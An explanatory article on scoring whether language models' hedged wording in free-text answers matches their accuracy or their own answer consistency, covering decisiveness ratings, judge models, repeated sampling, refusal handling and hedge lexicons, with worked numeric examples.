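# Scoring whether a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy in free-text answers

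## What is measured when an answer is worded with more or less confidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in prose, and their wording gives readers an impression of how far to trust each answer. An evaluation of expressed confidence tests whether the model's behaviour justifies that impression. The evaluator may check whether answers worded as certain are correct more often than answers worded as doubtful, or whether doubtfully worded answers tend to change when someone repeats the question. Research papers use several names for this subject, including linguistic calibration, verbalised uncertainty and faithful calibration.

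*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses the example question "When was Barack Obama born?" A model could give any of the answers below. The decisiveness figures are illustrative.

| Answer | Assertion | Decisiveness | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack Obama was born in 1961." | Obama was born in 1961 | 1.0 | yes |
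| "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure." | Obama was born in 1961 | 0.6 | yes |
| "It was either 1961 or 1962." | Obama was born in 1961; Obama was born in 1962 | 0.5 each | yes; no |
| "It was 1961. I am 70% confident." | Obama was born in 1961 | 0.7 | yes |
| "I don't know." | none | none | no claim to grade |

An assertion is a single claim extracted from an answer, with its hedges removed. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens or qualifies the claim, here "I think" and "I'm not sure". Decisiveness is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would assign to the assertion based only on the answer's wording. It depends on more than the number of hedges. The third answer contains no hedging phrase, yet nobody would read it as a firm claim about 1961. Correctness depends only on the world, so the assertion about 1961 is as true in the second answer as in the first.

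The table has no column for intrinsic confidence, a number from 0 to 1 for how certain the model is of the assertion, because it can't be determined from a single answer. Evaluators usually estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the new answers agree. The last row is a punt, a reply that gives no answer. A punt contains nothing to score, and Yona and colleagues excluded punts from their results. Punts made up about 1% of replies to a plain prompt and 10% when the prompt included an instruction to convey uncertainty, so changing the prompt also changes which questions are scored.

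### One hedged answer, step by step

Scoring takes six steps. The second answer in the table goes through them like this:

1. Get the answer. The model replies, "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure."
2. Extract the assertion. A judge model, meaning a language model that does the reading and grading, returns "Barack Obama was born in 1961."
3. Rate its decisiveness. The judge returns 0.6. (For comparison, the instructions that Yona and colleagues wrote for their judge give 0.8 to an example hedged only with "I think".)
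4. Measure the yardstick. If the yardstick is correctness, a reference answer settles the matter and the value is 1. If it is intrinsic confidence, the evaluator asks the question again, say 20 times. Fifteen replies are compatible with 1961 and five name another year, which gives 0.75.
5. Compare. Decisiveness of 0.6 lies 0.15 below intrinsic confidence of 0.75, so the answer's faithfulness is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Against correctness a lone comparison says little, since a 0.6 claim ought to come out true some of the time and false some of the time.
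6. Aggregate. For correctness, the evaluator gathers, say, 50 answers with decisiveness near 0.6. If 30 are right, the wording suits the accuracy; if only 20 are right, it overstates the accuracy by 0.2. For faithfulness, the evaluator averages the per-answer scores, and a second answer at 0.75 would bring the mean to 0.80.

Now suppose the judge overlooks "but I'm not sure" and returns 0.9 in step 3. The distance from 0.75 is again 0.15 and the faithfulness score is again 0.85, although the answer is now rated overconfident instead of underconfident. No later step would reveal the mistake. When confidence is compared with correctness, the answer would move to the group of claims that should be right nine times in ten.

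### Why free text is harder to score

Evaluators can avoid most of this with multiple-choice tests. If they have access to the model's internal probabilities, they can take the highest probability among the option letters as its confidence. Asking the model for a percentage is even simpler, because the number is in the text, but that does not make the number more trustworthy. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the methods on 23 open models and found that, on multiple-choice questions, letter probabilities tracked accuracy best, followed by hedged wording and then stated percentages.

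In free text, confidence is implicit. Hedges "are not directly comparable across samples" (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*), so evaluators have to convert them to numbers using a table of human ratings, a mapping learned from data, or a judge model that reads the phrase in context. The conversion is imprecise at best. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite experiments in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. When Terranova and colleagues asked ten English speakers to give lower and upper bounds for the confidence each hedged answer conveyed, the average interval was 23 percentage points wide. A decisiveness of 0.6 is therefore the middle of a wide range, and small differences between two ratings deserve little weight.

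An evaluator also can't reliably measure the confidence behind a model's hedges on one dataset and reuse the result on another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. They computed each model's average intrinsic confidence when it used a given hedge on one dataset, then used that average to predict its confidence in other answers with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average within a dataset and by 0.26 on a different one. Predictions for all 13 models were worse across datasets than within them.

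A reply may also contain several claims, each worded with its own degree of confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a reply that calls Obama an American politician without qualification but hedges the year of his birth. A single rating for the whole reply would describe neither claim.

Correct free-text answers can take many forms. "1961", "August 4, 1961" and "he was born in '61" all deserve full marks, but a grader that looks for matching strings will miss some good answers. This variety also affects the model's word probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that these probabilities attach to ways of phrasing a claim, so if a claim has many paraphrases, each may be improbable even when the model is certain of the claim. The comparison by Terranova and colleagues shows this effect. When they removed the answer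 options, the average probability of the answer's words lost its advantage over rated hedges and did slightly worse, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the hedges. Both errors are large on a scale from 0 to 1.

Human graders have trouble here too. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a dataset of chatbot answers to trivia questions. Asked about the tool used to sharpen a knife, the chatbot answered that it is called a whetstone. The reference answer was "steel". Two annotators marked the chatbot's answer wrong and one marked it right. All three rated it as expressing uncertainty, though it contained no hedge.

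### Three properties with similar names

Factual calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often answers are correct. Roughly 70% of the assertions whose wording conveys about 0.7 confidence should be true. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so it cannot be judged from a single one.

Faithfulness, or faithful calibration, is how closely the decisiveness of an assertion matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Each answer gets its own score, which can be computed without a reference answer. A model that learned a falsehood from its training text and repeats it every time without hedging is therefore perfectly faithful, even though its answer is wrong.

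Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the standard example of how it differs from calibration: a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its hedges don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

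### Where the measures came from

Mielke and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal version 2022) did some of the earliest work on whether hedging matches accuracy. They put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, and had annotators sort the replies into three levels of confidence: admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty, and answering confidently. The lower two levels were hard to tell apart, partly because the chatbot's minimum reply length led to replies such as "I don't know, but I do know that...". For the main analysis, the researchers merged these two levels and measured only whether a reply was confident or not.

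Only about 14% of the chatbot's confident answers were correct. The researchers then trained a predictor of correctness and used it to control how the chatbot phrased its replies, which raised that share to 38.9%. The improvement came almost entirely from hedging more. Of 3,793 test answers, the original chatbot gave 1,062 confidently and the adjusted one gave 72, so the number of correct confident answers fell from about 145 to about 28.

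In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem, as a percentage ("61%") or a word ("medium"). The training label was the model's accuracy on that type of problem. After training on addition and subtraction, the model was tested on other types of problem. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where lower is better) was 0.22, against 0.34 for guessing the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that fixed guess. Because the model states its confidence separately from the answer, as a number or one of a few agreed words, scorers don't have to interpret hedges within a sentence.

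Yona, Aharoni and Geva combined the two approaches in 2024 by giving hedged sentences a numeric score for decisiveness. They objected that the binary measure puts "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea, but" in the same class. They also compared decisiveness with the model's intrinsic confidence, estimated from 20 repeated answers, instead of with correctness. With an ordinary prompt, the five Gemini and GPT models they tested produced no hedges, even on questions where the repeated answers disagreed. Later studies, including Liu and Cohan's, generally instruct the model to hedge when uncertain, so their scores may not reflect how it words answers for users who give no such instruction.

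### What the wording does to readers

The wording of an answer would matter less if readers ignored it or could spot errors without it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested both possibilities with 301 participants. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. With the models' default explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer receives more confidence than a random wrong one, was about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance level. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained information about correctness that the default explanations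 did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. For all three models, participants were least confident in answers worded with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them identify errors. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This filtering is only a simulation, and on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices did not become more accurate. Still, the results are fair evidence that readers respond to hedges in the intended direction and that a well-placed hedge improves their judgement of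 an answer.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants the opening words of a model's reply to a hard geography question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time, and people tend to rely on plain openings such as "The answer is..." even more. An evaluator who treats unhedged text as neutral, with no confidence to score, would therefore leave out the wording that readers trust most. The same people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so decisiveness ratings based on English readers' judgements may be too low for Japanese answers.

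## Choosing the yardstick: correct answers or the model's own consistency

A model that gives the same false answer every time without hedging is perfectly faithful to its own consistency, but as overconfident as it could be when measured against correctness. The two yardsticks need different data and can rank models differently, so the evaluator has to choose between them before collecting any data.

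The table covers four cases. In each, the model either repeats its claim in all 20 further answers, or repeats it in 8 and contradicts it in 12. Firm wording has a decisiveness of 1.0 and doubtful wording 0.4. Lower is better for squared error, which is the Brier score of a single answer, and higher is better for faithfulness.

| Claim | Repeated in | Faithfulness, firm | Faithfulness, doubtful | Squared error, firm | Squared error, doubtful |
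|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| false | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| true | 8 of 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| false | 8 of 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.16 |

In the first and last rows, the same wording scores better on both yardsticks. In the middle rows, where the model always repeats a false answer or rarely repeats a true one, the better wording depends on the yardstick.

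### The case for consistency

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues gave two reasons for scoring a model's wording against its consistency. One is that a model can match its wording to its accuracy only if it can tell its true claims from its false ones, and models do this poorly in exactly the cases where a warning matters most. A model that cannot tell them apart at all can be calibrated only by hedging every answer equally, which doesn't help the reader decide which answers to trust. In principle, though, a model always has access to its intrinsic confidence.

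Their other reason is a thought experiment about a model that learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels so thoroughly that it never gives any other answer. If its confidence were scored against correct answers, the model would have to write something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure". That would misrepresent its state, since it isn't unsure.

Yona and colleagues (2026) also argue that consistency is the more feasible yardstick. A model may lack the information it needs to match its wording to the outside world, but its weights already contain what it needs to match its wording to its own tendency to repeat an answer. Anyone can then check that wording by asking the question again, since confident wording predicts the same answer and doubtful wording predicts a conflicting one.

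In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) take the similar view that initial training determines whether a model's range of answers includes the right one, and hedging only has to describe that range. They fine-tuned three open models to hedge, using the models' own repeated answers instead of reference answers to guide the training.

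The 2026 paper collects AUROC values from earlier studies of factual questions to show that models have limited ability to tell truth from error. Most values lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers withheld was still about 28%.

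These figures make a good case for hedging instead of refusing, but a much weaker one for choosing consistency over correctness, because a model that answers every question and hedges in line with its accuracy also keeps those correct answers. An AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 is also well above chance, so the model that must hedge everything equally is a limiting case. Real models have enough information to justify wording some answers more firmly than others.

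### The case for correctness

People ask a chatbot questions to find out what is true, and few care how often it would repeat the same answer. Decisiveness is a reader's estimate of how likely an answer is to be true, so a faithfulness score compares that estimate with how often the model repeats the answer. This comparison helps readers only to the extent that repeated answers tend to be true.

A model's more consistent answers do tend to be correct, within limits. Wang and Zhang drew five answers to each question from four models on three open-ended datasets and tested eleven scores based on agreement among the answers. The best score, which averages how strongly the repeated answers contradict the main one, had a mean AUROC of 0.78. For each hedge, Liu and Cohan correlated the intrinsic confidence behind it with the model's accuracy across datasets. The average correlation was positive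 for all 13 models, ranging from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.70 for the smallest Qwen3 model.

Doing well on one yardstick does not imply doing well on the other. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets and correlated each model's dataset-level faithfulness with the Brier score of its intrinsic confidence. The correlation was positive for every model, from 0.04 to 0.66. Because a higher Brier score is worse, faithfulness was, if anything, higher on datasets where the model's intrinsic confidence was a poorer guide to correctness. Many of the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero, but nothing in them suggests that an evaluator could infer one property from the other.

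Supporters of consistency accept that a faithful model will sometimes state falsehoods firmly. The 2026 paper calls these "honest mistakes" and says that only more knowledge will remove them. It compares the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating diagnoses from hypotheses, not for knowing everything. But patients also expect the firm diagnoses to be right nearly every time. The category is useful to a developer, who can add missing facts and adjust hedging separately, but a reader can't tell an honest mistake from any other firm statement.

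Someone who favors scoring against correct answers could also argue that the difficulty is temporary, because models may have an internal representation of truth that better methods will find. The 2026 paper expresses doubt that one representation could cover the many rare facts. That is a reasonable empirical prediction, but the feasibility argument would be considerably weaker if it turned out to be wrong.

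Correctness has to be the main yardstick for any claim that readers can rely on a model's wording. Consistency serves the narrower purpose of testing whether the hedges carry any information about the model. It is the natural choice for someone who is training a model to hedge or who has no reference answers. An evaluator with the budget for both should apply them to the same answers and directly count the false ones that the model states firmly and repeatedly, because an average on either yardstick alone would hide how many there are.

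### Grading answers against a reference

Exact string matching fails when answers contain hedges. Eikema and colleagues used a lenient version that accepts a reply if any reference answer appears in it. This takes little compute and is adequate for plain short answers, but it also accepts "It was either 1961 or 1962" if either year is the reference answer, and it ignores negation. One of their fine-tuned models wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." If the reference answer were Elsley, a lenient match would mark that sentence correct.

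Most recent studies use a judge model instead. Wang and Zhang gave GPT-5.1 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the model's answer was correct. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a list of accepted answers and asked whether the reply contained text equivalent in meaning to any of them. Because the reply only had to contain a match, an either-or answer could again pass. Grading each extracted assertion separately avoids this problem and also hides hedges that can sway the judge.

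The evaluator still has to decide how much detail an answer needs. If the reference answer is "Honolulu", a strict grader marks "Hawaii" wrong, which penalises a model that gave a coarser answer because it was unsure of the city. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested a prompt that asks models to give coarser answers when they are unsure. A grader that accepts any true answer is too lenient, because it would count "in the United States" as a correct and confident reply. The workable solution is to set a minimum level of detail for each type of question before looking at any answers.

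Evaluators also need a rule for grading partly correct answers. Suppose a model is asked who proposed the double-helix structure of DNA and replies, "It was probably Francis Crick." The reference answer lists Watson and Crick. An all-or-nothing grader gives 0, a grader that accepts any listed name gives 1, and one that awards partial credit gives 0.5. If the answer's decisiveness is 0.7, the squared errors are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.04, respectively. All three rules are defensible, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results can make a model look well or badly calibrated.

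Two competent judges can disagree even when they follow the same written rules. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, a study of compressing language models for financial work. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 each judged the same 3,000 free-text numerical answers, under instructions to accept equivalent forms such as 0.146 and 14.6%. They agreed on 91.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed on roughly 65% of the answers by chance.

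One of the researchers then labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. After weighting the two groups by how common they were, DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. Although these rates were similar, DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. When Ye and colleagues rescored everything with Claude, accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points.

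Their conclusions held after the change because they were comparing models with one another, and every significant difference kept its direction. Calibration results are more sensitive to the choice of judge because they depend on the absolute level of accuracy. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a decisiveness of 0.8. If a strict judge marks 36 correct (72%), the model looks overconfident by 0.08. If a lenient judge marks 42 correct (84%), the same model looks underconfident by 0.04. Anyone reporting calibration should therefore run a second judge on at least a sample, check the disagreements by hand, and examine whether each judge tends to be too strict or too lenient, as well as how often it agrees with people.

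### Measuring consistency by asking again

To estimate intrinsic confidence, as in the worked example about Obama's birth year, the evaluator resends the prompt *k* times, each in a new conversation. A judge model then checks whether each new answer contradicts the assertion. Yona and colleagues (2024) calculated confidence as 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ *k*).

Yona and colleagues measure agreement between answers by counting contradictions. They rejected two-way entailment, under which two answers agree only if each implies the other, and gave an example to show why. Suppose a model asked where Obama was born says "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half. The longer answer implies the shorter one, but not the reverse, so two-way entailment treats them as different answers and gives each a confidence of about 0.5. Neither contradicts the other, so counting contradictions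 gives 1.0. The second result is clearly the sensible one, and such cases are common because models often add details that nobody asked for.

Counting contradictions also has a weakness, because a vague answer can raise the scores of assertions that contradict each other. Suppose 10 of the 20 new answers are "Honolulu", 6 are "Hilo", another city in Hawaii, and 4 are just "Hawaii". The assertion "Honolulu" gets 0.70, "Hilo" gets 0.50 and "Hawaii" gets 1.0. The score for "Hawaii" is fair, since every answer is compatible with it. But the four "Hawaii" answers count in favour of both cities, so the cities' scores add up to more than 1, even though Obama cannot have been born in both. Two-way entailment would give the cities 0.50 and 0.30.

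Liu and colleagues took a third approach, adapted from an earlier method for detecting made-up content. Their judge checks whether each new answer supports the assertion. An answer gets an inconsistency score of 0 if it supports the assertion, 0.5 if the judge marks it "not applicable", and 1 if it does not support the assertion. The confidence is 1 minus the average score. If the judge treats the vague answers as not applicable, "Honolulu" gets a confidence of 0.60. Because the judge compares the assertion with each new answer as a whole, this method also works when the answers contain different numbers of claims, whereas the formula Yona and colleagues used in 2024 assumes one claim per answer.

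Any of these rules can mislead when a question has many right answers. A model asked for a prime number below 208 might say 7, then 13, then 101, and be certain of each. A judge that treats different answers as conflicting will still report low confidence. Yona and colleagues tried to keep only unambiguous questions with a single correct answer, though they admit their filter for one of the two datasets may be imperfect. For questions with many right answers, correctness is the safer yardstick.

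The new answers also have to be independent random draws from the model. Eikema and colleagues insist on this because other ways of choosing words distort the range of answers. For example, always picking the most probable next word would produce 20 near-identical replies and a confidence of 1.0 for every question. Liu and colleagues report generating their 20 answers by beam search, which keeps the most probable distinct word sequences. If those sequences are mostly rewordings of the model's most likely answer, the confidence estimate comes out too high. If answers are one word long, the estimate can come out too low, because the 20 sequences would be 20 different words, and a model that almost always says "1961" could appear to give 19 conflicting answers.

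A subtler mistake is to include the answer being scored among the repeated answers it is compared with. It always agrees with itself, which biases the estimate upward. If the true confidence is 0.5, the estimate averages 0.55 with ten answers including the original, and 0.6 with five. Eikema and colleagues reused their samples to save computation, but each time left out the answer they were scoring.

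Judges make errors at this step as well. On 100 hand-labelled pairs of answers, GPT-5 was 92% accurate at telling whether the answers contradicted each other. If the errors were equally likely in both directions, an 8% error rate would pull estimates toward the middle, so a true confidence of 1.0 would come out as 0.92 and a true 0 as 0.08. Yona and colleagues validated their judge by comparing its confidence scores for 100 examples with scores from their own labels, and found a correlation of 0.97. This suggests the judge orders the scores well, but correlation doesn't detect compression because it stays the same when all the scores shrink toward the middle together.

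### Refusals among the repeated answers

Sometimes the model answers at first but declines on a later attempt, with "I don't know" or advice to use a search engine. Under the 2024 instructions to the judge, such replies count as "no contradiction". A refusal among the repeats therefore raises the model's measured confidence, even though a refusal is excluded from the evaluation when it is the answer under test.

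In this example, 10 of 20 repeats agree with the assertion, 2 contradict it and 8 are refusals. For each of four rules, the table shows the resulting confidence and the faithfulness of a firm answer and a hedged one.

| Refusals count as | Confidence | Faithfulness at decisiveness 1.0 | Faithfulness at decisiveness 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no contradiction | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| half a contradiction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
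| nothing (dropped) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| a full contradiction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The firm answer scores better under the first rule, and the hedged one scores better under the other three. The second rule is the MetaFaith mapping, in which a refusal would naturally be "not applicable". However, the judge prompt printed in that paper offers only "Yes" or "No", so a judge that follows it literally has to put refusals in the first row or the last.

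The right rule depends on why the model declined. "I don't know" is evidence that the model is unsure, so treating it as agreement is hard to defend. If 19 of 20 repeats were "I don't know" and one agreed, the first rule would give a confidence of 1.0. A refusal caused by a content filter or a formatting failure is little evidence about the claim, so dropping it makes more sense, although 12 usable answers give a noisier estimate than 20. A sound evaluation reports how many repeats were refusals and recomputes the main result under a second rule. If the ranking of models changes, it depends on how refusals are handled.

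### How much sampling error to expect

Twenty answers are a small sample. If the model's true confidence is *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *k* independent answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). For *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 20, that is about 0.11, so estimates of 0.4 or 0.6 would not be unusual.

This noise also lowers the faithfulness score. If an answer's decisiveness and the model's true confidence are both 0.5, the answer should score 1. But the confidence estimate will usually be a little above or below 0.5, and an error in either direction counts as a gap. The table shows the average gap for perfectly faithful answers.

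| Repeated answers | Standard error, true confidence 0.5 | Average gap, true confidence 0.5 | Average gap, true confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Adding more questions does not help, because faithfulness uses the absolute difference, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Ten thousand perfectly faithful answers at a confidence of 0.5 would still score about 0.91 on average with 20 repeats, and about 0.81 with five. Scores from studies with different numbers of repeats therefore need to be adjusted before they can be compared.

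The penalty is also uneven. A model that words everything firmly has a decisiveness of 1.0, which is never below the estimated confidence, so the estimate's errors cancel out on average. If the model's true confidence is 0.5, its score averages 0.50 regardless of the number of repeats. With 20 repeats, the measured difference between this model and a perfectly faithful one shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.41, so sampling noise makes good hedging look less valuable than it is. A simple remedy is to simulate the score that a perfectly faithful model would get with the same number of repeats and report it beside the real one.

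The other remedy is to draw more answers, which takes much more computation. Testing 1,000 questions with 20 repeats each requires 20,000 extra answers and 20,000 comparisons by the judge, while grading correctness requires 1,000 verdicts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which proposes a method for rewording answers to fit their confidence, found that a signal from repeated sampling was the most robust of those it tested, but lists the computation required as a limitation. Liu and colleagues chose 20 repeats because earlier work found only marginal gains beyond that. Whether the gains are marginal depends on the size of the difference an evaluator hopes to detect. Reducing the average gap at a confidence of 0.5 from 0.09 to 0.05 takes about 64 repeats per question.

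## Extracting the claim and rating how decisively it is put

An evaluator who has chosen a measure still needs a list of the claims in each answer and a number for how firmly the answer states each one.

### A definition that includes a reader

Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of an assertion A, made in a response R to a question Q, as

dec(A; R, Q) = Pr[A is true | R, Q]

The reader sees only the question and the response, and has to set aside outside knowledge. "I think Obama was born in 1961" and "I think Obama was born in 1861" should get the same decisiveness score, even though most people know that 1861 is implausible.

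The definition draws on linguistic research into veridicality, the extent to which a text commits its reader to believing that an event happened. "Ann managed to sell the house" commits the reader to a sale, but "Ann hoped to sell the house" does not. "Ann said she had sold the house" falls between the two, depending on how far the reader trusts Ann. Yona and colleagues cite *Did It Happen?* (2012), in which de Marneffe, Manning and Potts studied how wording and context shape these judgements. If context matters this much, no phrase has a fixed probability of its own, so the definition needs a reader.

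On this definition, decisiveness is the probability that a claim is true, not a rating of tone. "It certainly wasn't 1962" is firmly worded, but it gives the claim "it was 1962" a decisiveness near 0. The definition also provides a way to check ratings. If an answer offers two claims that cannot both be true, their scores should not add up to more than 1.

### One prompt that extracts and rates

Yona and colleagues gave both jobs to one judge model, Gemini Ultra, in a single prompt. The judge had to extract every assertion in the answer and give each a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be true, based solely on the answer and with special attention to hedges. Four worked examples followed, all about the episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* in which the character JJ becomes a profiler. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like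 Human?*, reprint the prompt with these scores:

| Answer in the example (shortened) | Extracted assertion | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" it is season 6, episode 2 | season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 |
| season 6, "in either the first or second episode" | season 6, episode 1; season 6, episode 2 | 0.5 each |
| "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" it "may be" episode 2 | season 6, episode 2 | 0.6 |
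| "I don't know which episode you're referring to." | empty | 1.0 |

In the "I think" example, the judge removes the hedge from the assertion and records its effect in the score. The two scores for the either-or answer correctly add up to 1. The answer with three hedges loses only 0.2 more than the answer with one.

The 1.0 for a punt is a placeholder, since a reply without a claim has no decisiveness, and leaving it in the data inflates the average. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are punts and the other 90 have an average decisiveness of 0.70. Including the placeholders raises the average to 0.73, so the model seems more decisive because it declined to answer. Tao and colleagues instead give a refusal a confidence of 0, which would lower the average to 0.63. They keep those zeros when computing AUROC, since they reason that declining to answer also separates known from unknown, but drop refusals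 when computing ECE. Either convention works, but using one group's prompt with the other's scoring script will produce meaningless scores.

None of the four examples has a score below 0.5, so the judge has no guide for scoring "I doubt it" or "it could conceivably be". None contains a negation or an attributed claim either. The researchers chose the 0.8 for "I think" themselves, and others have chosen differently. Tao and colleagues gave their human raters an example in which "I believe" scored 60 out of 100.

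Yona and colleagues also tried asking the judge "Is this statement decisive?" and using the probability of a positive answer as the score. This worked less well, and it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

### Extracting first and rating second

Liu and colleagues use separate prompts to extract the claim and rate its decisiveness, both run on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The extraction prompt contains the answer but not the question, so "Episode 1, and John Reeves." becomes "The answer is Episode 1" and "The answer is John Reeves". Its examples are more varied than the originals and include a rambling reply that ends in a question mark, from which the judge should extract only "The answer is 2007".

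In one of the examples, the reply is "I think the answer is 3. You can vote when you turn 18", and the extraction keeps the 3 but drops the sentence about voting. This suits a test that grades only the final answer, but a judge that follows the example will also skip unhedged supporting claims, which the formal definition would count. In another example, the reply "unanswerable" yields an empty assertion, as a punt does. Two of the ten datasets that Liu and colleagues used, SelfAware and UMWP, contain questions with no answer, so "unanswerable" can be the correct reply. An evaluator that discards punts would neither credit the model for recognising such a question nor penalise it for firmly calling an answerable one unanswerable.

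The rating prompt, adapted from work by Ghafouri and colleagues, uses a scale of "linguistic assertiveness" from 0.0 to 1.0 and includes eleven scored examples. Some of the scores appear to be the average values that people gave each hedge in a survey, such as 0.689 for a sentence with "probably" and 0.506 for one with "about even". Other examples look like passages that people rated for tone, such as an angry paragraph about climate policy (0.779) and two questions about whether the reader is open to persuasion (0.011).

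These are two different scales. A reader can find the angry paragraph very assertive without thinking its claims are 78% likely to be true. Mixing the scales also makes the examples conflict. A sentence about evolutionary biology hedged with "likely" scores 0.267, far below the 0.689 for "probably", although survey respondents gave both words a median of 0.70. Another example begins "There's little chance that anyone other than" a named Peruvian writer directed the film *Mata*. Its score of 0.129 fits the phrase "little chance", but the whole sentence means that the writer very likely directed the film, and a reader would probably put that claim near 0.9.

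Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that this prompt agreed with human ratings better than the others they tried, so the judge presumably relies more on its general knowledge of English than on any single example. An evaluator who reuses the prompt would still do well to replace the conflicting examples and ask for a probability of truth.

A two-stage design must also specify what text the rater sees. The main text of the paper describes rating each assertion, while the appendix describes rating each response. The difference matters because extraction removes the hedges. The paper gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the model's intrinsic confidence is 1.0 in the profession and 0.5 in the year, and a careful reader would give the same numbers. The results might be as follows.

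| Text that the rater sees | Politician | Born in 1961 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| each extracted assertion alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| the whole response, for one shared score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| the whole response and the assertion to rate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

If the rater sees only the extracted assertions, every claim looks certain and good hedging cannot raise the score. Giving all the claims one shared score applies the hedge on the year to the profession as well. Yona and colleagues avoid both problems because their judge sees the full answer when it rates each claim. A two-stage evaluation can do the same by giving the rater the original answer along with the assertion.

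### Ways to get a number

The crudest method records only whether an answer contains a hedge, ignoring degrees of doubt. Two people applying the same word list will get the same result, but what counts as a hedge is not always obvious. Some of the answers that Yona and colleagues obtained by asking models to hedge begin "As of my last update", which limits the date of the information without expressing doubt about it. In an example from Liu and Cohan, the extraction step treated "often" as a hedge in a GPT-5 answer stating that colder oceans are "often more hostile" to algae. But "often" is part of the claim, and removing it makes the claim stronger and possibly false, even if the original was true.

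A lexicon assigns each phrase a number from a survey, usually the one by Fagen-Ulmschneider. According to Tao and colleagues, more than 120 people in that survey gave probabilities for 18 phrases. Liu and Cohan list 16 of the phrases with their medians, including "almost certain" at 0.95, "we believe" at 0.75, "likely" at 0.70, "unlikely" at 0.20 and "highly unlikely" at 0.05. A lexicon takes little compute, and anyone can inspect it and reproduce its results. But its coverage is poor. The 16 phrases do not include "I think", "maybe", "might" or "perhaps", which language models often use, and an evaluator has to decide what number to give any unlisted phrase.

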